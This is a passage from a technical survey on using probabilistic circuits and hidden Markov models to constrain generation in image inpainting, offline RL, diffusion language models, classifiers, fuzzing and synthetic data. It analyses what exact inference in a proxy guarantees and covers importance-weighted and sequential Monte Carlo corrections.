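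Tiramisu combines this distribution with the diffusion model's prediction by taking a weighted geometric mean for each pixel. The circuit computes its own conditional distribution exactly, but the combined distribution is not the exact conditional distribution of either model.

For images of 256 × 256 pixels, the circuit's part is also approximate. Circuits cannot yet model that many pixels well, so Liu and colleagues use a neural encoder to turn each image into a 16 × 16 grid of codes, one per patch, and train the circuit on the codes. The weights still apply to pixels, so the program draws a few images that fit them, encodes those images, and estimates a weight for each code. It then samples codes from the circuit and decodes them into pixels.

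The tests used photographs of faces, bedrooms and the varied objects in ImageNet, with seven masks that revealed only 5% to 20% of each image. The measure was LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person, so lower is better. Tiramisu averaged 0.421, and CoPaint, the diffusion method it builds on, averaged 0.427. Tiramisu beat CoPaint in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and mask. The improvement is consistent but small, and LPIPS is a rough guide when most of the image is missing, since a convincing result may look quite different from the original.

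In a test on faces, Tiramisu worked best when it used the circuit in only about the first 20% of the steps, which added about 10% to the running time. Using it in more steps made the images worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that circuits are better at controlling the overall content of an image, which the early steps determine, while the diffusion model is better at fine detail.

### Choosing actions

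Offline reinforcement learning aims to learn good behavior using only a fixed set of recordings. One approach trains a sequence model on recorded states, actions and rewards, then samples actions conditioned on a high return (the total of future rewards).

Conditioning on a high return can be misleading if outcomes are random. Suppose one action returns 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while another always returns 60. Conditioning on a return of at least 90 selects the first action every time, even though its expected return is only 10. In *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore aim to sample actions whose expected return is above a threshold.

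Conditioning on the expected return passing a threshold is provably NP-hard, even in a very simple model where an action has several parts that are independent given the return. Every marginal of that model is easy to compute, but the expected return passes the threshold when a sum of weights, one for each part of the action, is large enough. A threshold on a sum of weights also makes the average output of logistic regression intractable.

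The system, Trifle, approximates the sampling. It chooses the parts of an action, such as the forces at a robot's joints, one at a time. For each possible value, it multiplies the sequence model's probability by the circuit's probability that the return will reach the threshold. It then rejects actions whose expected return is too low and searches the rest for the best one.

The circuit computes expected returns exactly under its own distribution, even several moves ahead, because it can sum over all the states in between. Trifle only approximates the probability that several future rewards add up to at least the threshold, because it treats the rewards as independent.

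Liu and colleagues tested Trifle on simulated robots that run, hop or walk, using a scale on which random actions score 0 and a well-trained agent scores 100. Adding Trifle to an existing method, Trajectory Transformer, raised the average over nine tasks from 78.9 to 83.1. Trifle also did better in a taxi game where moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. In that game, Trajectory Transformer has to sample possible futures, which makes its estimates less accurate.

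Another test limited the force at the robots' feet. Each limit concerns a single variable, so the circuit can condition on all of them exactly. This lets Trifle account for a limit on a later part of the action when it chooses an earlier part. The hopping robot scored 109.6 with Trifle and 100.0 with Trajectory Transformer. The other two robots' scores differed by 4.1 and 1.5 points, less than the typical variation between runs.

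### Filling many positions in a text at once

A diffusion language model starts with every position in the text masked. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens, keeps some of its predictions and masks the others again. It can therefore produce several tokens at once and in any order.

The prediction is factorized, meaning the network outputs a separate distribution for each position and the program draws each token independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* gives an example of the problem this causes. If the output must be a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, but independent draws can also produce "..". Checking each position separately does not help, because a full stop is allowed in either position.

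Factorization also allows an exact solution. A factorized distribution is a circuit with a single product node, so it is compatible with the circuit of any automaton. The program multiplies the model's probability for each token at each position into the automaton's edges, runs the backward recursion and samples a complete valid text. It needs no HMM or training.

Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 at the first position and 0.3 at the second, and gives "." the remaining probability at each. Independent draws produce ".." with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Conditioning removes ".." and divides the other probabilities by 0.72, which gives 0.58 for "1.", 0.25 for "11" and 0.17 for ".1".

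Each step draws a complete valid text, so the tokens it keeps always have at least one valid completion, and the finished text obeys the rule. The probabilities are exact only for the factorized prediction at that step. Conditioning each step separately does not sample exactly from the model's finished texts under the rule, which remains intractable. With a nondeterministic automaton, even a single step may be inexact, because a text can have several accepting paths.

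Processing the positions one by one more than doubled the running time in a test on function calls. A faster version first samples the automaton's state in the middle of the text. Given that state, the two halves are independent, so the program can split both at the same time, then all four quarters, and so on. A text of 256 tokens needs 8 rounds of splitting instead of 256 steps, and the extra running time fell to 4%.

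The table shows results for Dream-7B, an open diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, when it always chose the most probable tokens:

| Task | Obeyed the rule without conditioning | Correct without conditioning | Correct with conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Function calls in Python | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
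| Countdown | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Database queries | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Maths with symbolic expressions | 80.2% | 39.9% | 40.2% |

The improvement depends on how much of the task the automaton covers. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its automaton accepts only correct equations that end at the target, so the perfect score does not measure the model's arithmetic. The Sudoku automaton fixes only the layout and the digits already in the grid, because enforcing the rules for rows and columns would take an exponentially larger one. For database queries, conditioning made every query valid but hardly increased the number of correct ones, so most of the repaired queries must still have been wrong.

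Function calls can also be valid but wrong. When a user asked only to set an air conditioner to cool mode, the model also set the wind strength to "HIGH". The function allows that value, but the reference answer was "MID".

The recursion also gives each token's probability under the rule, which the program can use to decide which tokens to keep. A diffusion model normally keeps the tokens with the highest confidence before conditioning. Measuring confidence after conditioning instead raised accuracy on Python function calls from 61.5% to 69.7%.

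### Circuits in the output layer

An automaton cannot correct mistakes that no rule describes. If two masked words follow "He is from", a factorized prediction may mix San Diego and New York into "San York". Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, address this problem by adding a circuit to the model's output layer. At each step, their system, CoDD, samples from

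p(x | context) = p_network(x) · p_circuit(x) / Z

The first factor is the network's factorized prediction, and the second represents which tokens tend to occur together. The prediction provides one weight for each token at each position, so one pass through the circuit computes Z exactly.

If the network gives "San" and "New" a probability of 1/2 each at the first position, and "Diego" and "York" 1/2 each at the second, independent draws produce "San York" a quarter of the time. A circuit that mixes only the pairs "San Diego" and "New York" would rule out "San York". A trained circuit has to cover a whole vocabulary, so it should make such combinations rarer without eliminating them.

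CoDD can leave the network unchanged and train only the circuit, which takes about three hours on one graphics card. When the model had only 64 steps to write an answer, CoDD raised accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K from 34.0% to 56.4%. CoDD conditions on the text so far rather than on a rule. A program could also multiply CoDD's circuit by an automaton's circuit if the two were compatible.

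*Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2025) uses an output circuit to speed up models that write text one byte at a time. A model that predicts eight bytes independently of one another may answer a question about South Africa's capitals with "Cretoria", a mixture of Cape Town and Pretoria. In the paper's system, MTPC, the network sets the weights of a small circuit for each new context, and the circuit drafts up to 16 bytes jointly. The original model then accepts or rejects the drafted bytes in a way that preserves its own distribution over text, so a poor draft only slows generation.

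MTPC made a model called EvaByte generate text 5.15 times as fast as it does one byte at a time, and sped up a byte-level version of Llama 3.2 by a factor of 2.24. Most of this gain comes from drafting several bytes at once. Using the circuit instead of drafting the bytes independently increased the speed by a factor of only 1.17.

### Classifiers that output only valid combinations

Some classifiers assign several labels to each input, and the labels may depend on one another. For example, anything labeled "cat" should also be labeled "animal". An ordinary output layer predicts each label separately, so it can easily break such a rule.

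In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) replace a neural network's output layer with the product of two circuits. One represents a distribution over combinations of labels, with weights that the network sets for each input. The other represents the rule that the labels must satisfy, and it must be compatible with the first circuit. The network can instead set the weights of the rule's circuit directly, which avoids multiplying the two circuits.

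Here the circuit is the classifier's own output distribution, not an imitation of another model as in Ctrl-G, so exact inference in the circuit is exact for the whole classifier. Training maximises the probability of the correct labels given the rule, and every combination of labels that breaks the rule has probability zero.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on three tasks. The network had to find the shortest path in a small grid, predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others, and find the cheapest route across a map from the game Warcraft II. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of valid ones:

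| Output layer | Grid path | Sushi ranking | Warcraft route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels | 5.6 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 2.7 | 55.0 / 56.9 |
| Separate labels, trained with a penalty for breaking the rule | 28.5 / 75.2 | 15.0 / 69.8 | 59.4 / 61.2 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6 / 100 | 20.8 / 100 | 78.2 / 100 |

On the Warcraft maps, the separate predictions got slightly more individual squares right than the new layer did (97.7% against 96.3%), but 43% of their routes were invalid. A valid path can still be wrong, as more than 60% of the new layer's grid paths were.

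The layer can also improve accuracy over a method that already guarantees valid outputs. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with HMCNN, a classifier whose predictions always respect the label hierarchy. Their layer got every label right significantly more often on 11 of 12 datasets. On images of microalgae, it did so 58.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for HMCNN.

If the product circuit is not deterministic, Ahmed and colleagues look for the most probable combination of labels by replacing sums with maximums. This may miss the most probable one, but the combination it finds is still valid.

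### Circuits that generate or plan the output

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many automatically generated inputs. *ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) generates these inputs with a circuit and no neural model. It compiles the circuit from a context-free grammar, such as SQL's, and a maximum length.

The circuit has a sum node for each grammar symbol and each run of positions it could cover. The children of a sum node are product nodes, one for each applicable grammar rule and each place the run can be split in two. The circuit can therefore generate only sequences that follow the grammar. If a sequence has several parses, its probability is the sum of their probabilities. This causes no error because the circuit defines its own distribution and does not have to match another model's.

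The weights are learned from example inputs. A standard probabilistic grammar gives each rule one fixed probability, but in the circuit the same rule can have different weights in different places. The weights can therefore capture, for example, that HAVING is more common in queries with GROUP BY. The circuit can also compute the probability that a query contains JOIN, or generate only queries that do.

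ExplainFuzz had lower perplexity on new inputs than a probabilistic grammar in six of seven formats, and lower than an HMM in five. The differences from the HMM were small (1.34 against 1.41 for SQL). The HMM's main weakness is that it does not enforce the grammar. In a test on another format, only 12.9% of its samples were grammatical.

Baiget and colleagues also planted artificial bugs in a database and an XML program. They compared ExplainFuzz with Grammarinator, a tool that makes grammatical changes to example inputs:

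| Method | SQL bugs triggered | XML bugs triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarinator | 35.3% | 10% |
| ExplainFuzz without conditioning | 39.7% | 82.5% |
| ExplainFuzz with conditioning | 63.3% | 100% |

Conditioning accounts for most of the improvement on SQL, but on XML most of it comes from learning the distribution. The test suits conditioning because many of the artificial bugs depend on particular tokens, such as GROUP BY, that a tester can require. A tester looking for an unknown bug would have to guess which tokens to require.

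The circuit works with placeholders, such as "ID" for any name, and a separate program fills in the actual names and values. The guarantee covers only the grammar of the sequence, so a query can still fail when it runs.

In *CircuitSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) use a circuit to plan synthetic training data and a language model to write it. A plan lists attributes and relations and must obey a schema, which might rule out a diagnosis of pregnancy for a male patient. The circuit is a probabilistic sentential decision diagram compiled from the schema, so it cannot produce an invalid plan.

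A 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes training examples together with their plans, and a program discards any plan that breaks the schema. The remaining plans determine the circuit's weights, and a smaller Llama model learns to turn plans into text. An optimisation step can then adjust the weights so that rare attributes appear as often as the user wants, while changing the distribution of plans as little as possible.

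On logic puzzles, all of CircuitSynth's outputs obeyed the schema, compared with 12.4% of those from the smaller Llama model alone. This result depended on compiling the schema into the circuit. In a separate test without that step, 18.8% of outputs broke the rules, more than the 12.5% for the larger model that supplied the examples.

The guarantee for the plan does not extend fully to the text. A mask keeps the language model's output compatible with the plan only if the automaton behind the mask represents the plan correctly. Between 97% and 99% of the facts in the generated data matched the plans. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports 98% for the puzzles overall but 100% at every level of difficulty. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the circuit may become too large if a schema has many interlocking rules.

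### Where the exact guarantee survives

An exact method can ensure that every output meets the condition and that the valid outputs have the right relative probabilities. When a system combines a circuit with another model, validity is easier to preserve than the relative probabilities, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied. The relative probabilities of the valid outputs usually change.

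| System | What always meets the condition | What the exact probabilities describe |
|---|---|---|
| Tiramisu | The known pixels, if a program pastes them in | The circuit's prediction, for small images only |
| Trifle | Limits on individual parts of an action | Expected returns under the circuit |
| Automata in diffusion language models | The whole text | The factorized prediction at one step |
| Semantic probabilistic layers | The combination of labels | The classifier itself |
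| ExplainFuzz | The sequence of placeholders | The generator itself |
| CircuitSynth | The plan | The distribution of plans |

Semantic probabilistic layers and ExplainFuzz keep both guarantees because the circuit defines the final distribution, so there is no other model to match. CircuitSynth keeps them only until the language model starts generating text. Tiramisu and Trifle multiply the circuit's probabilities by those of a neural model, so the result is not an exact conditional distribution of either model. When automata constrain a diffusion language model, each step is exact if the automaton is deterministic, but the steps together do not produce the conditional distribution of the finished text.

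Letting the circuit define the distribution works for labels, plans and short sequences of placeholders, which vary far less than ordinary text or photographs. For text and photographs, the systems described here still rely on a neural model for the detail.

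## What does exact inference in an approximate copy guarantee about the steered model?

A circuit that steers a language model is a proxy, because a program queries it in place of the language model. Calling such a system exact could mean that every output obeys the rule, that the lookahead probabilities are correct for the proxy, or that the outputs follow the language model's own conditional distribution. Ctrl-G, whose proxy is a hidden Markov model (HMM), is exact in the first two senses, but these do not guarantee the third.

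The first example with the tokens a, b and c shows the difference. In that example, the language model begins with a 90% of the time, and the second token must be c. The true lookahead probabilities are 0.01 after a and 0.5 after b. Suppose a proxy estimates them as 0.02 and 0.4. Steering then weights a by 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and b by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040, so a comes first in 0.018 / 0.058 = 31% of outputs.

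| Method | Lookahead after a | Lookahead after b | Outputs that begin with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Steering with the proxy | 0.02 | 0.4 | 31% |
| True conditioning | 0.01 | 0.5 | 15% |

Every output ends in c under all three methods, so a program that only checks the rule cannot tell them apart.

### Why every output obeys the rule

Let L̂(prefix) be the proxy's lookahead probability after a given prefix. For an HMM, it is an average over the possible next tokens:

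L̂(prefix) = Σᵥ p_HMM(v | prefix) · L̂(prefix, v)

Suppose L̂ is above zero before the first token, which means that the HMM gives at least one valid text a probability above zero. L̂ is an average of its nonnegative values after each possible next token, so some token v has L̂(prefix, v) > 0. If the language model also gives v a probability above zero, the product of the two is above zero and the program can choose v. It never chooses a token whose product is zero, so L̂ is still above zero after the choice. The same argument applies at every step. After the last token, L̂ is 1 if the text obeys the rule and 0 if it does not, so an L̂ above zero means that the text obeys the rule.

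The proof holds only if the language model gives some probability to a token that can still lead to a valid text. Language models do this, but many programs then discard all but the most probable tokens. If none of the remaining tokens can lead to a valid ending, every product is zero and generation cannot continue. The program has to apply the lookahead probabilities before it discards any tokens, and it must not round very small lookahead probabilities to zero.

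Generation must also use the length that the table assumes. If that length is 128 tokens and a server stops the text after 100, a required phrase may still be missing.

Finally, the rule has to cover every tokenization of a word, so Ahmed and colleagues convert each candidate text to its standard tokenization before checking it.

The proof doesn't require the proxy to resemble the language model. An HMM with random parameters would give the same guarantee, as long as its probabilities were above zero. This is how Deco-G's poorly matched HMM could lower Llama's maths score by more than 20 points while every answer contained the required phrase.

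### When the distribution is also right

A single step of steering is correct if the proxy is off by the same factor for every candidate token. If it overestimates all the lookahead probabilities by a factor of two, the factor cancels when the program rescales the products. In the example, the estimate is 2 times the true value after a and 0.8 times after b, so the odds of a against b are 0.45 instead of 0.18, too high by a factor of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5.

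Small errors can build up over many steps. Suppose each estimate is between 0.99 and 1.01 times the true value. At one step, the chosen token's estimate may be 1% too high while the estimates for nearly all the alternatives are 1% too low, which makes the token's probability too high by a factor of up to 1.01 / 0.99 ≈ 1.02. Over 100 steps, the text's probability can become too high or too low by a factor of up to (1.01 / 0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.4.

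That worst case requires an unlucky error at every step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a milder case. A model picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each step, and the rule forbids *c*. The true lookahead probabilities after *a* and *b* are equal, but the estimate after *a* is slightly too high. With a 1% error, the steered model picks *a* 50.25% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 100 *a*'s is then 1.64 times as probable as it should be, but the total variation distance from the correct distribution over 100-token texts is only about 2%. For 10,000-token texts, it is about 20%. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it nears its maximum.

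The errors need not build up if the estimates are consistent with the language model, a condition that also appeared in the analysis of NADO. For an HMM, the reason is visible in the formula for a whole text. At each step, the program divides by

N(prefix) = Σᵥ p_LM(v | prefix) · L̂(prefix, v)

Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a valid text x under steering:

q(x) = [p_LM(x) / L̂(start)] · Πₜ [L̂(x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / N(x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

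If N equals L̂ after every prefix, the last product is 1 and all valid texts have the right relative probabilities. But L̂ is an average weighted by the HMM's next-token probabilities, and N is weighted by the language model's. Exact inference makes the lookahead probabilities consistent with the HMM, but it doesn't guarantee the consistency with the language model that the formula requires.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that the total variation distance for n tokens is at most 2nε, where ε is the largest relative mismatch between L̂ and N. With 100 tokens and a mismatch of 0.1%, the distance is at most 0.2. With a mismatch of 1%, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1. Drawing more outputs does not reduce the error, since each one comes from the same wrong distribution.

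Sun and Meel acknowledge this limit in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (September 2026). Their theorems compare NFA-LM with steering by the HMM's exact lookahead probabilities, and the bounds do not cover the gap between the HMM and the language model. They leave reducing or eliminating the reliance on the HMM to future work.

### Correcting the distribution with weights

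A program can correct the distribution by giving each finished draft an importance weight, which is the draft's probability under the language model divided by its probability under steering. Ctrl-R uses the same kind of weight in training. In the example, "ac" has weight 0.009 / 0.310 = 0.029 and "bc" has weight 0.05 / 0.690 = 0.0725. Among 1,000 steered drafts, about 310 are "ac", with a total weight of 9, and 690 are "bc", with a total weight of 50. The weighted share of "ac" is 9 / 59, which is the correct 15%.

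To produce one output, the program picks a draft at random with probability proportional to its weight. With a single draft, this changes nothing. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* describes the resulting estimate as consistent but biased, meaning that it converges to the right distribution but is off on average for any finite number of drafts. The table shows how often the chosen draft begins with a, for which the correct figure is 15%:

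| Source of the drafts | 1 draft | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 90% | 81% | 67% | 31% |
| Steering with the proxy | 31% | 22% | 18% | 16% |

Masking needs 16 drafts to come as close as the inaccurate proxy does with one. Few masked drafts begin with b, and these have 50 times the weight of the others. With the proxy, the weights differ by a factor of only 2.5.

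In longer texts, each step multiplies the weights again. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) explains that they can become increasingly unequal until a single draft dominates. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) avoids this by correcting the drafts, called particles, while they are still unfinished. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It adds a token to every particle, drawn from a proposal distribution such as the masked or the steered one.
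2. It updates each particle's weight to account for the difference between the proposal and the target.
3. If the weights have become too unequal, it draws a new set of particles from the old one with probabilities proportional to the weights, then makes the weights equal again.

The target for an unfinished text can include the proxy's lookahead probability. If the proposal is the steered distribution, each update then multiplies the particle's weight by N / L̂, the mismatch that makes errors build up. In the example, the update for a particle that begins with a is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, because c is half as probable as the proxy estimated. For a particle that begins with b, it is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. The two updates differ by a factor of 2.5, as before.

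Reweighting cannot recover a text that the proposal never generates. If the proxy gives "ac" a probability of zero, no particle begins with a, and every output is "bc", however many particles the program uses. The proposal must therefore give some probability to every text that the language model could produce under the rule. A tiny probability can have the same effect in practice. If "ac" appears once in a million drafts, a thousand particles will probably all be "bc" with equal weights, with no sign that anything is missing.

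Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove an error bound that separates this problem from ordinary sampling noise. They analyse SMC that proposes tokens from the unsteered language model and uses an imperfect lookahead estimate in the weights. For N particles and any number M ≥ 1, the total variation distance is at most

n · √(M · C / N) + the share of badly underestimated texts, summed over the steps

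C is the largest factor by which conditioning raises the probability of any next token. A partial text counts as badly underestimated if its correct probability is at least M times what the estimates imply. Adding particles shrinks only the first part. For n = 100, C = 10 and M = 2, 20 million particles are enough to reduce that part to 0.1, though fewer may also be enough. Experiments typically use fewer than a hundred.

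The accuracy of the lookahead matters more as texts get longer. In Zhu and Lu's analysis, the number of particles includes a factor of (1 + ε)⁶⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, where ε is the mismatch and n is the number of tokens. With a mismatch of 1%, this factor is about 370 for 100 tokens and 8 × 10²⁵ for 1,000. In the worst case, any method that only samples next tokens and queries the estimates has some exponential growth. The amount of computation stays polynomial if the mismatch shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

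Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, corrects the distribution using a single text, adding a token or deleting the latest one at each step. It adds token v with probability proportional to p_LM(v | prefix) · L̂(prefix, v), and it deletes the latest token with probability proportional to L̂(prefix). Errors in the estimates L̂ change how long the algorithm spends on different unfinished texts, but they do not change the relative frequencies of finished texts in the long run, because the program checks the rule exactly at the end. If the estimates are within a constant factor of the truth, producing a text of n tokens takes a number of steps that grows roughly as n³. For 100 tokens, that is about a million steps, although the versions in the experiments stopped much sooner, at the first finished text.

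### Function calls, sentences and SQL

In June 2026, Dang and colleagues used SMC with three proposals. The first was an ordinary mask. The second was their mask that accounts for the number of tokens left, which they call globally constrained decoding. The proof that every output obeys the rule also applies to this mask, with a 1 or a 0 in place of L̂. The third proposal takes a weighted geometric mean of the language model's next-token probabilities and those of an HMM multiplied by the automaton. The importance weights correct for the geometric mean and for the duplicate paths that the HMM counts when the automaton is nondeterministic.

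The function-calling test had 1,000 requests, a limit of 128 tokens and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. An answer was correct if it called the right function with the right arguments. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in JSON format:

| Proposal | 2 particles | 16 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| HMM with 1,024 states | 68.6 | 71.5 |
| HMM with 16,384 states | 69.2 | 71.6 |

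With the larger HMM, four particles gave 70.5% accuracy, more than 16 particles gave with the ordinary mask. Some of the difference comes from calls that ran out of tokens before they were complete, which can happen only with the ordinary mask. Going from 4 to 16 particles hardly reduced these failures, raising the share of valid outputs by just 0.14 percentage points. The mask that tracks the remaining tokens was also much more accurate than the ordinary mask, though it needed more particles than the HMM.

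Each proposal slows generation by a different amount:

| Proposal | Time per token, relative to no constraint |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 1.08 |
| Mask that tracks the remaining tokens | 1.10 |
| HMM with 1,024 states | 3.11 |
| HMM with 4,096 states | 4.87 |
| HMM with 16,384 states | 10.2 |

Needing fewer particles therefore does not necessarily save time. If running time grows in proportion to the number of particles, four particles with the largest HMM take more than twice as long as 16 with the ordinary mask. The smallest HMM seems the better choice, since with 16 particles it was only 0.1 points less accurate than the largest. Sampling 2 million texts to prepare an HMM also took about two hours on one graphics card, and training it then took between 12 minutes and three hours.

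For CommonGen, the task of writing a sentence from keywords, Dang and colleagues used GPT2-large and the HMM from GeLaTo. They measured the average BLEU score of the weighted particles rather than that of the best sentence from a wide search. The HMM's proposals gave better scores than masking with the same number of particles. Including the HMM's lookahead probability in the weights improved the scores further. Without that term, resampling favours openings that are probable on their own, even if the keywords are unlikely to follow.

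The SQL test had 500 questions about databases, and an answer was correct if the query returned the right result. The HMM had 1,024 states. The table shows the percentage of correct queries:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Mask that tracks the remaining tokens | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| HMM | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

With eight particles, the HMM beat the simpler mask by only 0.1 points, less than one question, although it required extra computation at every token. With one particle, where no correction is possible, the HMM did worse than both masks, so an approximate lookahead can evidently be worse than none. The small differences in the table are not reliable, because the sampling error for 500 questions is about two percentage points.

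These scores are also an indirect test of the distribution, because a sampler can move closer to the correct distribution without giving more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues found that better lookahead estimates were associated with lower sampling error in a task where they could compute the correct lookahead. On maths problems, though, estimates that seemed further from the truth were often associated with more correct answers.

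### Resampling around a draft

Ahmed and colleagues avoid training a proxy for the whole language model. Their method, locally constrained resampling, builds a simple distribution around each draft:

1. The language model writes a draft d without any constraint.
2. For each position, the program computes the probability of every token, given all the other tokens in the draft. To do this, it scores every text that differs from the draft in one position.
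3. It treats the positions as independent, combines their probabilities with the rule's circuit, and samples a valid text x exactly from the result.
4. It repeats this for many drafts, weights the valid texts and picks one in proportion to its weight.

If near_d is the independent distribution around d, the weight of x is

w = p_LM(x) · near_x(d) / [p_LM(d) · near_d(x | rule)]

The denominator is the probability that the procedure produces this draft and this valid text. The numerator is for the reverse step, from the valid text back to the draft. For a fixed x, near_x(d) sums to 1 over all possible drafts, so the numerators sum to p_LM(x). This is why the weighted samples converge to the language model's conditional distribution as the number of drafts grows. With few drafts, the only guarantee is that the samples obey the rule.

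In the example with a, b and c, the valid texts begin with a 90% of the time before weighting, no less often than with a mask. Most drafts do not end in c, and the method redraws the first token to fit the draft's original ending before the rule changes that ending to c. The weights must then make all of the correction. The method should work better when a small change to a typical draft would make it valid. Scoring the variants also takes a lot of computation, because a 20-token draft has about a million of them with GPT-2's vocabulary.

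Ahmed and colleagues tested locally constrained resampling on routes across Warcraft maps, with a small neural network that writes routes step by step. On its own, the network found an optimal route 62.0% of the time, and 76.6% of its routes were valid. Drawing many routes and resampling them without a circuit raised these figures to 69.1% and 84.5%, while locally constrained resampling raised them to 78.1% and 100%.

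With the method, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters also solved every Sudoku puzzle it was given, each with ten empty cells, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 26.2% from a prompt. We can learn little about the language models from this comparison, because the circuit contained the rules for rows, columns and squares, and in a puzzle with only one solution, those rules allow only one number in each empty cell.

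### Rules that miss their purpose

Rohatgi and colleagues prompted a small Qwen model to write a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Only 6 of 10,000 unconstrained attempts avoided the letter for 32 tokens. With a mask blocking tokens that contain "e", the model wrote that Vicky "wants to buy two hamburgars", then listed the prices of a sandwich and a ravioli. The text avoids the letter, but it misspells "hamburgers" and reads like the start of a maths problem. GPT-4o mini rated the texts as more coherent when the model was allowed to backtrack.

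Even perfect conditioning would not rule out misspelled or nonsensical outputs. Suppose one in every million texts the model writes is a good story without an "e", and nine avoid the letter through misspellings or nonsense. Conditioning on the absence of "e" keeps these proportions, so nine out of ten outputs would still be bad. A better proxy would reproduce this nine-to-one ratio more faithfully. The risk is greatest for rules the model seldom follows by itself, because the texts that do follow them may mostly do so by accident.

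Banning words has a similar weakness as a way to prevent toxic text. Ahmed and colleagues gave Llama 3 a list of forbidden expressions and prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation:

| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.3 | 38.3 |
| Masking the listed expressions | 12.5 | 32.4 |
| Locally constrained resampling | 11.0 | 28.0 |

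Both methods banned the same list of expressions. Resampling probably did better because it also lowers the probability of openings that tend to lead to a banned expression. Still, more than a quarter of the toxic prompts led to text that contained no banned expression but was toxic, since text can be hostile without using any of them.

Compliance rates can therefore mislead as a measure of quality. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows that compliance rates can also overstate what an unsteered model has learned, because some constraints are easy to satisfy by chance. If two statements are each true or false at random, "A or B" holds 75% of the time and "A and B" holds 25% of the time. Richardson and colleagues subtract the chance rate from the compliance rate and divide by the largest possible improvement over chance. A model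 that satisfies the constraint 80% of the time then scores 0.20 for "A or B" and 0.73 for "A and B". With steering, compliance is 100% whatever the model has learned, so it is not evidence of the model's ability.

A stricter rule can close some loopholes. An automaton that accepts only dictionary words would reject "hamburgars", but it would need many more states and would still accept a correctly spelled maths problem in place of a story.

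## Why do circuits predict less well than neural models, and can the gap be closed?

A hidden Markov model (HMM) that steers a language model supplies only the lookahead probabilities, so its own clumsy prose never appears in the output. But the lookahead probabilities depend on the probabilities the HMM assigns to possible continuations, and context changes those too little. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained an HMM to imitate GPT2-large and compared its predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". The words "season" and "game" are much more likely after the first opening, but the HMM's two predictions were almost identical. If a rule required the word "season", this HMM would give both openings nearly the same chance of satisfying it.

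Zhao and colleagues compared circuits with Transformers and traced the gap to how a circuit turns its summary of the context into a prediction, and to the fixed tree that determines how the circuit combines parts of the context.

### Averages of fixed distributions

In the two-state HMM from the earlier examples, state 1 emits a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and state 2 emits them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Every prediction is a weighted average of these two distributions, so no prefix can raise the probability of b above 0.4 or lower it below 0.3.

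More states help, but only up to a point. A token can have a probability above 1/2 only if some state emits it with a probability above 1/2, and each state can do this for just one token. GeLaTo's HMM has 4,096 states, so across all contexts it can give a probability above 1/2 to at most 4,096 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Language often requires such sharp predictions. For example, the next word after "the United States of" is almost certainly "America".

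A Transformer also summarises the prefix in a limited list of numbers, but it uses them to compute a score, possibly negative, for each token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales the results to sum to one, so adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. Suppose each token's score is the sum of the logarithms of its probabilities in the two distributions above. Before rescaling, b gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, compared with 0.06 for a and 0.05 for c. After rescaling, b has a probability of 52%, whereas any weighted average of the two distributions would give it between 30% and 40%. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises b's probability to more than 99.8%.

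To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues gave each kind of model both kinds of output. The last column gives the number of parameters when the summary of the prefix has 128 numbers:

| Model | Summary of the prefix | Prediction | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMM | Probabilities of the hidden states | Weighted average | 6.45 million |
| Logit-HMM | Logarithms of those probabilities | Softmax | 12.93 million |
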